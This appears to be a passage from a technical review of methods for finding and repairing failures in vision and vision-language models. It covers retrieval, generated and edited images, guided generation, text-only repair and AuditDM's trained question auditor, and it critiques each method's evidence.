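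The two scores on the repaired slice are consistent with a group of as few as 16 images, so the gain there is uncertain. Outside that slice, the repair lowered overall accuracy unless the overlapping group was at least 1.7 times as large as the group that lost 3.8 points. The researchers attribute the loss to overfitting, meaning that the model adapted too closely to the 20 images. Training a small network on a single slice, with 20 passes over the same pictures, is close to the worst case for fine-tuning, while the huge network and five small training steps were close to the best. The experiment had no control arm, so other training on 20 images might have lowered accuracy as much.

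### Rare concepts and their common names

Some failures involve objects the model has rarely seen. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a night snake" and choosing the closest. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* that CLIP reaches 60% to 80% accuracy on ImageNet this way but stays below 10% on more than ten classes, including the night snake.

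They suspected that these concepts were rare in the training data, so they counted the captions that mention each one. A language model listed each concept's synonyms, a program searched hundreds of millions of captions for them, and a second language model removed false matches such as "tiger shark" for "tiger". Concepts with fewer captions had lower accuracy on ImageNet and on most of the eight other benchmarks. Their first remedy needs no images and replaces each class name with its most frequent synonym. For example, "cash machine" becomes "ATM", which is ten times as common in the captions. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 62.6% to 66.0%, which shows that some apparent gaps in a model's visual knowledge are gaps in vocabulary.

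Their second remedy, REAL-Linear, retrieves images:

1. Find the images whose captions contain any synonym of the concept.
2. Rank them by how closely the caption's embedding matches the average embedding of the synonyms.
3. Keep the same number for every concept, usually 500, so that common concepts don't dominate.
4. Freeze CLIP and train a new linear classifier *W* on the embeddings of these images and of the concept names.
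5. Add its weights to those of the text-based classifier: $\bar{W} = W + W_{zs}$.

REAL-Linear reached 67.8% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for REACT, an earlier method that retrieved 10,000 images per concept and fine-tuned CLIP on them. Training for ImageNet took 256 hours of GPU time with REACT and two minutes with REAL-Linear.

The gains were mostly on concepts that were already common. Parashar and colleagues split each benchmark's classes into the rarest fifth and the rest, then averaged the results over nine benchmarks.

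| Method | Accuracy on the rarest fifth | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 52.5 | 65.7 |
| Most frequent synonyms | 56.9 | 67.8 |
| REAL-Linear | 56.0 | 72.5 |

REAL-Linear, which retrieves up to 500 images for each concept and trains on them, did slightly worse on average for rare concepts than using synonyms for their names, although it did better on ImageNet (58.9% against 56.2%). Across the nine benchmarks, it widened the gap between common and rare concepts from 13.2 points to 16.5. A benchmark of satellite photographs accounts for part of this. Without that benchmark, REAL-Linear gained 4.5 points on the rarest fifth of concepts and 7.0 on the rest, beating the synonyms on both. When it searched captions from a dataset five times as large, its gains were 5.2 points on the rarest fifth and 7.6 on the rest, so the extra data helped the rare concepts but did not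 close the gap.

### What retrieval can't supply

Retrieval is limited because a model's rare cases tend to be rare on the web too. One CLIP-style dataset was built by searching for 500,000 phrases and keeping at most 20,000 images for each, in an attempt to balance it. Parashar and colleagues found that the average phrase yielded only about 1,200 images, and more than half, including "tailed frog" and "poke bonnet", yielded fewer than 50. If a model fails on tailed frogs because few people photograph them, a search engine will not find many more images of them.

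Specialised images are scarcer still. Parashar and colleagues could retrieve at most one image each for two classes of the satellite benchmark, annual crops and herbaceous vegetation. The satellite images they found were sharper than the blurry test images. A classifier trained only on retrieved images scored 15.6% on this benchmark, compared with 51.5% with no training, and adding the text-based classifier only brought the score back to 51.5%. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) describes the same shortage for another satellite dataset, where the researchers used ten retrieved images per class instead of their usual 500. Gao and colleagues expect retrieval from LAION-5B to work poorly for biomedical images too.

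Even when retrieved images are plentiful, their distribution may differ from that of the task's images. In *Few-Shot Recognition via Stage-Wise Retrieval-Augmented Finetuning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell retrieved web images from benchmark images. Its accuracy averaged 90.2% over five benchmarks and reached 98.5% for satellite images. When they fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on retrieved images alone, CLIP did worse than the best methods that use no training images from the task, partly because of this difference and partly because common classes dominated the retrieved set.

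Liu and colleagues first fine-tune the encoder on a mixture of retrieved images and a few labelled ones from the task, then retrain only the last layer on the labelled ones. The second stage resembles the last-layer retraining that Kirichenko and colleagues used against spurious cues, but here the encoder has learned its features partly from web images. Liu and colleagues report more than six points of improvement over earlier methods across nine benchmarks. Fine-tuning on the few labelled images alone gave more than three points, so it is worth collecting some before any large search.

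*Active Learning via Vision-Language Model Adaptation with Open Data* (2025) supplements retrieved images with human labels for a limited number of the task's own images, starting with the classes that retrieval under-represents.

The search method determines which slices a repair can reach. Caption search takes little compute, but it misses details that captions rarely mention, such as snow on a stop sign in a street photo. AdaVision's search uses CLIP to compare the images themselves, so it can find the snow. However, Gao and colleagues note that CLIP's results get worse as descriptions become more complex, especially when swapping the objects changes the meaning, as with "a cup on a book" and "a book on a cup". A search based on CLIP would probably also return both pictures of a CLIP-blind pair when asked for one, so it is poorly suited to repairing models that inherit this weakness.

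Retrieved images also lack most of the labels that training requires. A detector needs boxes, a captioning model needs a correct caption for each image, and a VLM needs a question with the right answer. A person or a stronger model has to supply these. Gao and colleagues' participants also found captioning failures, such as misidentified oven mitts, but the researchers did not repair them.

Lastly, a search can't return the same stop sign at the same corner with and without snow unless someone photographed both. Such a pair would show the model exactly which difference to ignore, and editing or generating images can produce one.

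## How does repair with generated data work?

A developer who wants pictures of the same stop sign with and without snow can make them with an image generator. Most repairs with generated data use Stable Diffusion, an openly available model that turns a written description into a picture. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the description, until a picture remains. Because it learned from a very large set of captioned web images, it can combine things that photographers rarely capture together, such as a barber chair in pink fabric. The description also supplies the label, but the picture sometimes doesn't match it. For example, a picture made from the words "a white cat on the grass" may not show a cat. Much of the work in these methods goes into keeping picture and label in agreement.

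### Prompting with a caption of the failure

The simplest approach is to describe the slice in words and give the description to the generator. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, automated the description. For each class, their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on held-out images and record which ones it gets wrong.
2. Turn the images into CLIP embeddings and fit a linear support vector machine, a classifier that draws a flat boundary between the errors and the correct answers.
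3. Take the direction perpendicular to that boundary. The further an embedding lies towards the error side, the more the image resembles the model's mistakes.
4. Score the CLIP embeddings of a list of candidate captions along the same direction. To count only the added detail, subtract the embedding *r* of a generic caption such as "a photo of a cat" from the embedding *c* of the specific one:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert}$$

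5. Give the caption that scores as hardest to Stable Diffusion.

The captions were tested on known failures, created by removing most images of one subtype from each of 20 broad categories, such as beavers from aquatic mammals. In 80% of the categories, the caption naming the reduced subtype scored as hardest.

They then tried a repair on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. A classifier trained on the whole collection makes few errors, so they used a weaker one trained on a fifth of it. Its hard cases included white cats on grass and black dogs. They generated 100 images per class from the hardest captions, added them to the training set and retrained the last layer. One control used images from generic captions, and another used images from easy captions, such as "a photo of a cat inside". They tested on the real photographs closest to each caption in CLIP's embedding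 space.

Images generated from the hard captions raised accuracy on the hard photographs more than generic images did. Images generated from the easy captions had no such advantage on the easy photographs. This suggests that the repair worked by filling a gap in the training data, since matching the test pictures alone would have helped in both cases. Jain and colleagues present the gain only as curves, without a summary number. Their method also finds only one direction per class, so it can miss a second, unrelated weakness.

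HiBug, the 2023 predecessor of HiBug2, builds its prompts from attributes. Xu and colleagues reran two versions of it to compare with SafeFix. The first uses a prompt that names only the class, while the second fills in a template with the attributes on which the model errs most, such as hair colour, skin colour and expression for a portrait.

A prompt alone doesn't control the details it leaves out, so the new portraits may differ from the training set in pose, framing and lighting. The generator can also get the named attributes wrong. According to Xu and colleagues, a standard diffusion model prompted for a sad, darker-skinned woman with red hair often produces a darker-skinned man with black hair.

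### Editing real training images

SafeFix starts from real training images and tries to change only the attributes that define the failing slice. Its main test case is a classifier that decides whether the person in a CelebA portrait is wearing lipstick.

**Diagnosis.** GPT-4 with vision proposes attributes, and a smaller model that answers questions about images labels each portrait with a value for each attribute. A program then lists the rare-case slices. For ResNet-18, a small image classifier, these included red hair, brown skin and a sad expression. Red hair appeared in 2,484 of the 80,000 training portraits.

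**Editing.** ControlNet is an add-on that makes Stable Diffusion follow a drawing as well as a text prompt. SafeFix extracts a map of soft edges from a training portrait, and the generator paints a new portrait along those edges to a prompt that asks for "vibrant red hair and brown skin, in sad emotion". The new image *x′* keeps the label of the original:

$$y(x') = y(x)$$

For example, an edit should turn an image of a cheerful, black-haired woman without lipstick into one of a sad, red-haired woman without lipstick. The edges preserve the face and pose but not colour, and lipstick is mostly colour, so the edit can accidentally add lipstick and change the label.

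**Filtering.** A VLM with about 7 billion weights (Qwen2.5-VL or LLaVA-v1.5) answers yes-or-no questions about each new image's edited attributes and label, and SafeFix discards the image if any answer is wrong. About 70% of the CelebA edits passed. Typical failures include a portrait whose background turned red while the hair stayed the same, and a barber chair that turned pink but still looked like leather.

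The filter makes mistakes too. Qwen2.5-VL accepted about 80% of the sad expressions and LLaVA-v1.5 more than 95%, so if they judged similar images, at least one of them was often wrong. Xu and colleagues note that people also find some of these expressions ambiguous.

The accepted images are added to the original training set, and the classifier is retrained on the combined set for 20 epochs. Generating 1,000 images takes about an hour on one graphics card, and filtering them takes ten minutes.

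The second test case, ImageNet10, has ten ImageNet classes, such as backpacks and desks, and its usual target slices are pink objects and fabric objects. The table gives percent accuracy on all validation images after adding 1,000 images for CelebA and 100 for ImageNet10. ViT is a larger classifier, and CLIP here means the CLIP image network trained as a classifier. SafeFix used the Qwen2.5-VL filter.

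| Task and model | No repair | HiBug, class prompt | HiBug, attribute prompt | SafeFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 90.68 | 90.87 | 90.93 | 91.69 |
| CelebA, ViT | 85.07 | 85.65 | 87.60 | 87.65 |
| CelebA, CLIP | 89.85 | 89.86 | 90.03 | 90.72 |
| ImageNet10, ResNet-18 | 71.81 | 71.98 | 73.27 | 74.08 |
| ImageNet10, ViT | 97.46 | 96.95 | 97.45 | 98.01 |
| ImageNet10, CLIP | 93.73 | 93.75 | 93.35 | 94.25 |

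SafeFix scored highest in every row, but its lead over the better HiBug version ranged from 0.05 to 0.81 points. ImageNet10 has 2,600 validation images, so the largest lead there is about 21 images. The tables give one score per condition, with no spread across runs. According to the description, all the networks started from random weights, but some may have been pretrained, because a ViT rarely gets near 97% after 20 epochs on 10,400 images without pretraining.

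Targeting failures helped ResNet-18 more than it helped the ViT. Xu and colleagues also ran Mask-ControlNet, which generates varied faces without targeting failures. With 1,000 images, it raised ResNet-18 by 0.13 points on CelebA, compared with 1.01 for SafeFix. It raised the ViT by 2.38 points, compared with 2.58 for SafeFix, so almost all of the ViT's gain was possible without diagnosing its failures.

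Both editing and filtering seem to help. With 1,000 generated images, ResNet-18 reached 90.93% accuracy using HiBug's attribute prompts, 91.15% using the same prompts with filtering, 91.35% using unfiltered edits, and 91.69% using filtered edits. With 5,000 images, however, filtering the prompted images lowered accuracy slightly, from 90.87% to 90.73%.

### One validation set for two jobs

Xu and colleagues divide their data into a training set and a validation set, and describe no separate test set. They use the validation images both to decide which slices need repair and to measure whether the repair worked.

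This favours the repair because, as with HiBug2, some of the chosen slices probably look weak only by chance. Suppose a classifier is right on 72% of fabric objects in general, about the same as its overall accuracy. On a sample of 41 fabric objects, it will get 27 or fewer right about one time in four, and the slice will look at least six points worse than average. If the developer retrains the classifier in any way, its errors will fall on somewhat different images, and the slice will probably seem to recover.

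The actual figures are close to this example. Accuracy on fabric objects rose from 65.85% to 75.61%, which fits a change from 27 to 31 correct out of 41. Accuracy on pink objects rose from 69.90% to 74.76%, which fits a change from 72 to 77 out of 103. The repaired model got about 59 more images right over the whole validation set, so most of the improvement came from outside the two target slices.

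The same pattern is stronger on CelebA. After SafeFix added 10,000 edited portraits, the number of red-haired people that ResNet-18 classified correctly rose from 559 to 567 out of 621, while its total number of correct classifications rose by about 206. The diagnosis of red hair as a bug slice is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues give the original accuracy on red hair as 89.01% in one place and 90.02% in another. The second figure is 0.66 points below the overall accuracy, which is less than their one-point margin for a bug slice.

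Their best evidence for targeting is an experiment with the CLIP network, which did badly on yellow hair but not on red hair, although both were rare. Adding yellow-haired portraits raised accuracy on yellow hair by 5.14 points, while adding red-haired portraits lowered accuracy on red hair by 0.81 points, or about five people. Rarity alone didn't predict which data would help. However, yellow hair was targeted because it scored low, so some of its gain may be a recovery by chance. A control model retrained with a different random seed and no added images would have measured that.

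This problem has less effect on comparisons between SafeFix and HiBug's attribute prompts, because both used errors from the same validation images. A third set of images would remove the problem, and Chen and colleagues used one when they tested HiBug2.

The claim that SafeFix introduces no new bugs rests on a count of rare, low-accuracy slices. After repairing ResNet-18, Xu and colleagues reran the diagnosis on the same validation images, and the count fell from 10 to 4 on CelebA and from 13 to 7 on ImageNet10. This compares only totals, so some of the remaining slices could be new. The count also excludes slices above the rarity limit, however much their accuracy fell, and covers only attributes on the original list. Xu and colleagues report that it is sensitive to the thresholds. A direct test would list the slices before and after the repair and count regressions on new images.

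### Letting the classifier steer the generator

Captions and edits depend on a person or model naming the right attribute. The classifier's errors can guide the generator instead. Stable Diffusion and the classifier are both differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in the prompt would change the classifier's loss on the resulting image.

Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, used this to search for prompts that cause failures. Their prompt isn't made of words. It is a short list of embeddings *w*, which a program adjusts to minimise

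$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim g(y,w)}\left[-\mathcal{L}(f(\tilde{x}),y) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(\tilde{x},w)\right]$$

The generator *g* makes an image $\tilde{x}$ for the label *y*, and *f* is the model under repair. The first term shrinks as the model's loss grows, so it favours images that the model gets wrong. The second term uses CLIP to keep the images close to the conditions where the model will operate, which the developer describes in words or with unlabelled photographs. Without this term, the search may find strange styles that cause errors but never occur in use.

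The search can also produce images that no longer match their labels, because the easiest way to make a model wrong about a giraffe is to draw something else. In one experiment, the generator put an elephant beside the giraffe, so "giraffe" was no longer a fair label. To counter this, Yeo and colleagues stopped the search once the loss reached a set level, started generation from a partly noised copy of the original photograph, and preserved the animal's own pixels while generating only its surroundings. For animal photographs, they also replaced the first term with one that rewards uncertainty instead of wrong answers.

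On a version of Waterbirds where every training bird appeared on its matching background, the guided search tended to produce the missing combinations, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. When few images were generated, these worked better than images from any other prompt. Unguided search for errors did no better than the plain prompt "nature", and did worse as the number of images grew.

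The second test used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with two camera locations kept out of training. A ResNet classifier trained with 2,224 added images reached 72.94% when the images came from a plain prompt and 83.97% when they came from guided error-seeking prompts. Some of this gain comes from 256 unlabelled photographs from the test locations, which were used for the guidance but not for the plain prompt.

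Making images for the specific model being repaired mattered more for the ViT than for the ResNet. The ResNet did almost as well with images made for the ViT (83.87%) as with images made for it. The ViT reached 77.21% with its own images but 72.61% with those made for the ResNet, slightly below the 73.07% it reached with images from the plain prompt.

The third test was depth estimation, in which a model predicts the distance to each point in an indoor scene. The table gives the average error, so lower is better. The corruptions include blur and noise, and the geometric ones depend on the shape of the scene.

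| Added training data | Clean images | Corrupted images | Geometrically corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.35 | 4.93 | 4.79 |
| Images from the prompt "room" | 2.47 | 5.03 | 4.17 |
| Images from random prompts | 2.38 | 4.96 | 4.11 |
| Images from error-seeking prompts | 2.49 | 4.36 | 4.02 |
| The same, starting from the original photograph | 2.59 | 4.20 | 3.88 |

The best repair cut the error on corrupted images by 15% but raised it on clean images by 10%, so its overall benefit depends on how often the camera produces blurred images. Images from random prompts gave three quarters of the gain on geometric corruptions but none on ordinary ones, so the value of the search depends heavily on which failure is tested.

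Yeo and colleagues also compared one round of searching and training with eight rounds that used the same total number of images, and the two ended at about the same error. *Deliberate practice*, a method from Meta, gives more reason to repeat the search. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, train a classifier entirely on generated images and add new ones whenever its accuracy on real validation images stops improving. The new images are ones that the current classifier finds uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its predictions:

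$$H(f(x)) = -\sum_{y} f(y\mid x)\,\log f(y\mid x)$$

Entropy $H$ is zero when the classifier gives one class all the probability and highest when it gives every class the same probability. At each denoising step, the program adds $\omega\nabla H$ to the generator's noise estimate, which pushes the emerging picture towards higher entropy. $\omega$ sets the strength of this push.

On ImageNet, training on 640,000 images made in this way gave better accuracy than training for the same number of steps on 13 million images generated before training. Steering generation too strongly toward uncertain images lowered accuracy, probably because the most uncertain images are often malformed. The kinds of images the model found difficult changed during training. For the class "school bus", early rounds produced buses in odd colours, and later rounds produced odd shapes and viewpoints. A set of failures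 collected once may therefore be out of date before the repair finishes, although this work aimed to raise overall accuracy, not to repair a known slice.

This experiment avoids the validation problem in SafeFix. It uses the validation images to decide when to generate more data, but it never trains the classifier on ImageNet's 1.3 million real training images, so these can serve as a second test. The final classifier scored 55.1% on the validation images and 55.7% on the second test.

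### Training on descriptions without any images

A classifier that works on CLIP embeddings can be repaired without images. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) introduced DrML, which trains an image classifier on sentences.

It is surprising that this works, because CLIP doesn't put an image and its caption in the same place. All embeddings have length 1, yet the average distance between an image and its caption in the COCO collection is 1.18. But the difference, $g = x - y$, is roughly the same vector for every pair. Suppose a linear classifier has weights *w*. Its score for an image is then

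$$w\cdot x = w\cdot y + w\cdot g$$

If *w* has no component along *g*, the last term is zero and the caption gets the same score as the image. Ordinary training tends to produce such weights because the image embeddings barely vary along *g*, so weight in that direction doesn't help to separate the classes, and the usual penalty on large weights removes it. Subtracting the average image embedding from every image and the average text embedding from every sentence closes the gap directly, and this improved the transfer further.

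To repair a slice, DrML generates many sentences that combine its attributes, such as a bird species and "on the ocean", and continues training the classifier on their embeddings with the correct labels. The researchers tested it on three planted failures. In Waterbirds, the background was a spurious cue. A set of faces, sampled in proportion to Montana's population, had few images of some racial groups. A set of simple shapes had only orange triangles and green squares during training, so the classifier had not seen other combinations of colour and shape. The researchers report clear gains on the failing slices and little effect on other images.

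In all three cases the responsible attributes were known, which makes the right sentences easy to write. The gap is less constant for single images than for whole classes. Its average cosine similarity with the mean gap was 0.94 for COCO classes and 0.70 for individual pairs, where 1 means identical directions. A narrow slice lies somewhere between a class and a single pair, so the transfer may be less exact there than for a whole class. Sentences also can't restore detail that CLIP's image encoder has lost.

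### Generated against retrieved images

Stable Diffusion learned from web images that a developer could also search directly. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) asked whether generated images add anything beyond those real ones. They fine-tuned a CLIP model either on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 or on real images from LAION-2B, the dataset of two billion captioned images that the generator had trained on. They filtered both sets the same way, keeping the 30% of images in each class that best matched the class name. The five tasks were recognising everyday objects (ImageNet), textures, aircraft models, car models and flower species.

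At equal size, the retrieved images matched or beat the generated ones on every task, with the widest gap on aircraft. There, a linear classifier trained on the original CLIP encoder reached 64.9% accuracy. Fine-tuning CLIP on 139,000 generated images raised this to 68.7%, and fine-tuning on 139,000 retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. On ImageNet, cars and flowers, fine-tuning on generated images sometimes lowered CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. Adding generated aircraft images to the full retrieved set also lowered accuracy.

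Wrong details explain part of the gap. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated images often showed the wrong engines or wheels. The encoder can still learn from such an image because it looks like an aircraft, but the model can't learn from it which aircraft is an A320.

The comparison is limited as evidence about repair because it covered whole classes, not slices on which a model had failed. It also tested only versions 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, because their training data were public. The supply of images to retrieve is limited too, and a caption search of LAION-2B yielded only 139,000 aircraft images after filtering. Geng and colleagues suggest that generated images may be most valuable for combinations that are rare or absent in the source data, and many repairs need images of such combinations. They also cite earlier work in which researchers adapted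 a generator with real scans, and a network trained on the medical images it generated outperformed one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION.

The closest result to an opposite finding in 2025 comes from deliberate practice, where Askari-Hemmat and colleagues compared a classifier trained on 9.1 million generated images with one trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million real ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

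| Test images | Trained on real images | Trained on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 82.6 | 55.1 |
| ImageNet V2 | 70.9 | 49.3 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs) | 29.4 | 13.4 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 44.6 | 57.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 32.5 | 36.0 |

Generated images worked better than real ones on renditions and sketches but much worse on photographs. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because the real images came from ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, rather than from a search of the generator's training data. A developer could probably have retrieved drawings and sketches from LAION too. Xu and colleagues left HiBug2 out of their comparison because it retrieves images instead of generating them, so their results don't show whether generated or retrieved images work better for discovered slices either.

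### When the generator's traces become a cue

Generated pictures carry traces of the generator, such as blurred edges and oddly drawn eyes. To measure how much these traces harm training, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which kept much the same scene but added the generator's traces. On a scale from 0 to 1, any amount of noise lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy on aircraft, while accuracy on ImageNet didn't fall much until the strength reached 0.5. Even at 0.5, training on the altered photographs produced a better model than training on fully generated images, so both the traces and the wrong content contribute to the gap between generated and retrieved images.

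In a repair, the generator's traces can do more specific damage. Suppose the only generated pictures a developer adds to a detector's training set are 1,000 pictures of snowy stop signs. Every image with the generator's traces then contains a stop sign. The detector can lower its training loss by learning to report a sign whenever those traces are present, just as a Waterbirds classifier learns to rely on the background. A car's camera produces no such traces, so the detector would still miss a real sign under snow.

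A milder version of this problem can occur even when the traces don't predict the label. After SafeFix added 10,000 edited portraits, about 80% of the training images of red-haired people were generated. A network with enough capacity can learn to recognise lipstick separately on generated and real red-haired faces, and it would still score very well on the training set. The small gain on real red-haired people is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

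The developer can weaken the cue by generating contrasting images as well as images of the failure. For the stop sign, that means using the same generator to make snowy junctions with no sign, signs in clear weather, and clear-weather junctions with no sign, so that the generator's traces appear equally often with and without a sign and with and without snow. The CIFAR-10 repair by Jain and colleagues did part of this by generating 100 images for every class. SafeFix also does part of it, because each edited portrait keeps its original label, although the filter may reject one label more often than the other.

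Testing on generated images would hide a network's reliance on quirks of the generator. Xu and colleagues divided generated images into training and validation sets and trained a new network. With 10,000 images, it reached 91.21% on SafeFix images and 81.66% on HiBug images, which they take as a sign that SafeFix images are more consistent and better labelled. That may be so, but a network that relied on the generator's quirks would also score well, since both sets come from the same generator. It is safer to test on real photographs of the slice that the developer has used neither to find the failure nor to choose the training settings.

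## How are vision-language models trained on failures found automatically?

Repairing a VLM requires questions it gets wrong, paired with correct answers, and writing thousands of these by hand is slow. Several recent methods use other models to write the questions, judge the VLM's answers and supply the correct ones, so the reliability of the repair depends on those models.

### Training a model to provoke disagreement

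Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Differences That Matter*, trained one VLM to find questions that another gets wrong. They call the method AuditDM and the question-writing model the auditor. The auditor starts as Gemma3-4B, an openly available Google model with about 4 billion weights. The model under repair is the target. An ensemble of VLMs from the PaliGemma2, Gemma3 and Qwen2.5-VL families, which never includes the target itself, serves as the reference. Training the auditor repeats four steps:

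1. The auditor looks at an image and writes a question about it, a command for editing it, or a caption for a slightly altered version. An image editor or generator turns the command or caption into a new picture.
2. The target and the ensemble both answer the question.
3. A judge compares the meaning of the two answers. The score *s* is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree.
4. Training makes the auditor more likely to write the things that scored 1.

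The fourth step uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced to improve language models at mathematics. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the high-scoring kind. GRPO compares outputs within a group. The auditor writes several outputs for the same prompt, and the *advantage* of output *k* is its score relative to the rest:

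$$\hat{A}^k = \frac{s^k - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose the auditor writes eight questions and the target disagrees with the ensemble on two of them. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so those two questions have an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six have about −0.58. Training makes the auditor more likely to write the first two and less likely to write the other six. If the target disagrees on all eight, or on none, every advantage is zero and the auditor learns nothing from the group.

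After 1,000 training steps, the auditor needs only one attempt to make an image-question pair that the target model is likely to get wrong. The researchers tested this by having it make a new pair from each of 20,000 pairs in VQAv2, a standard set of questions about everyday photographs. The target was PaliGemma2-3B. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 supplied reference answers, and people checked the cases where the two disagreed. The auditor's pairs exposed an error 91.1% of the time, compared with 21.4% when the same system was only prompted to write challenging questions, without the training.

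Sorting the failures by type showed each model's weaknesses. PaliGemma2-3B did poorly on world knowledge, reading clocks and comparing sizes. The much larger PaliGemma2-28B was worse than the 3B model at counting and recognising colours, and more often described things that weren't in the picture. A developer could treat each failure type as a slice.

### Can agreement among models serve as the label?

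When the target and the ensemble disagree, AuditDM treats the ensemble's answer as correct and trains the target on it. This assumes that a question is probably meaningful and answerable if the ensemble agrees on an answer, and that the target is rarely right when every model in the ensemble is wrong.

Liu and colleagues checked 1,000 such disagreements by hand and found that the target was wrong in 81.3% of them. The rest were not model errors, because either the question was ambiguous and both answers were defensible (11.5%) or the image didn't contain the answer (7.2%). That is much better than the result of Qi and Wang, who mined failures with stored labels and found that only 45 of 100 were clear model errors.

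The check has no separate category for questions that the target answered correctly and the ensemble answered incorrectly, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. A question that both got wrong would presumably count as a target failure, even though its training label would be false.

The hand check's 81.3% is also hard to reconcile with the 91.1% success rate, because errors should be more common among questions where the target and the ensemble disagree than among all the auditor's questions. Ambiguity probably explains most of the difference. Gemini and GPT-5 each give one answer to an ambiguous question, and a target that gives another defensible answer counts as wrong. Real failures and ambiguous questions together make up 92.8% of the hand-checked sample, close to the 91.1%. The true success rate may therefore be nearer 80%, still far above the rate for prompting alone, unless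 that rate is inflated much less.

The auditor's reward doesn't discourage such questions. The reward is 1 whenever the target and the ensemble give different answers, whether the target is wrong, the ensemble is wrong or the question has two good answers. If they make the same mistake, the reward is 0, so the auditor isn't rewarded for finding failures that all the models share.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two language models often choose the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate or come from the same developer. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested three frontier VLMs on pointing to a place on a screen. When a model chose a wrong point, a second call to the same model chose the same wrong point in 64% to 83% of cases, and a different model did so in 29% to 48%. *The Visual Insensitivity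 Gap* (2026) collects images on which three separately trained VLMs confidently give the same wrong answer.

PaliGemma2 and Gemma3 both come from Google and use SigLIP image encoders, so their votes are probably less independent than they look. Using models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that language models used as judges make about as many shared errors across providers as within one. It proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges that tend to make the same errors.

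Other question-writing systems get their labels differently. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) bases the question writer's reward on the judgement of a single reasoning VLM. *FuzzingRL* (2026) uses GPT-4o as the judge, with a person taking over when GPT-4o isn't confident. The human check would catch many ambiguous questions, but not the ones where GPT-4o is confidently wrong.

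### What the AuditDM repairs gained

For the first repair, the researchers fine-tuned PaliGemma2-3B separately for each benchmark. The auditor made one new example for every original training example, and the researchers mixed the new data with the old after filtering. The table gives the scores in percent, including those of the unrepaired 28B model.

| Benchmark | 3B model | 3B model with AuditDM | 28B model |
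|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (everyday photographs) | 84.8 | 86.7 | 85.8 |
| GQA (relations between objects) | 68.1 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| OK-VQA (outside knowledge) | 64.1 | 69.2 | 70.6 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 76.0 | 85.3 | 84.6 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 73.6 | 77.5 | 76.1 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 54.0 | 63.8 | 61.3 |
| RefCOCO (finding a described object) | 76.3 | 77.8 | 77.3 |

The repaired 3B model beat a 28B model on six of the seven benchmarks, but the comparison favours the 3B model because the 28B model had only the original training data. The experiment also had no control arm with the same number of untargeted new examples, so the results don't separate the effect of targeting from the effect of extra data.

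A smaller experiment at a lower image resolution shows which parts of the method helped. On AI2D, new questions alone raised accuracy from 74.7% to 78.2%, edited images alone raised it to 76.3%, and the best combination raised it to 79.4%. Regenerating whole diagrams lowered accuracy, probably because the generator draws diagrams badly. On RefCOCO, where the answer is a region of the image, only editing helped. The researchers could keep the described object in place during an edit, but they could not reliably get the correct region for a new question or a regenerated image.

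The second repair did have a control. The researchers collected 1.3 million images, used auditors saved at several stages of training to write questions for them, and fine-tuned Gemma3-4B for two rounds. For the control, they fine-tuned the same model on the same images, but an unmodified Gemma3-4B wrote the questions for images that had none.

| Benchmark | Gemma3-4B | Same images, no auditor | AuditDM |
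|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (broad multiple choice) | 67.6 | 69.6 | 75.0 |
| MMT-Bench (broad multiple choice) | 53.2 | 54.8 | 58.9 |
| SEED-Bench (broad multiple choice) | 65.7 | 66.9 | 72.9 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 39.6 | 40.5 | 45.2 |
| MMStar (questions that need the image) | 46.1 | 45.6 | 52.4 |
| RealWorldQA (practical photographs) | 54.5 | 56.3 | 61.4 |
| POPE (is the object there?) | 85.1 | 84.2 | 85.5 |

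Liu and colleagues give the MMBench score after repair as 73.8 in their introduction, but their results table lists that score for the larger Gemma3-12B. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, the repair raised scores by 5.6 points and the control raised them by 0.9, so extra training on these images explains little of the improvement.

The control doesn't settle whether the targeted questions caused the improvement. AuditDM's answers came from an ensemble that can include stronger models than the target, and a small model often improves by learning from a stronger model's answers, whatever the questions. The paper doesn't report where the control's answers came from, or whether both arms had the same number of examples. A stricter control would have paired ordinary questions with the ensemble's answers and matched the amount of data.

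They also trained new auditors against the repaired model, which is the right kind of retest, but used them only to generate the next round of data. They say this cycle lowers failure rates over time but don't report how often the new auditors succeed. A drop in that rate from 91.1% would have been direct evidence that failures had become harder to find.

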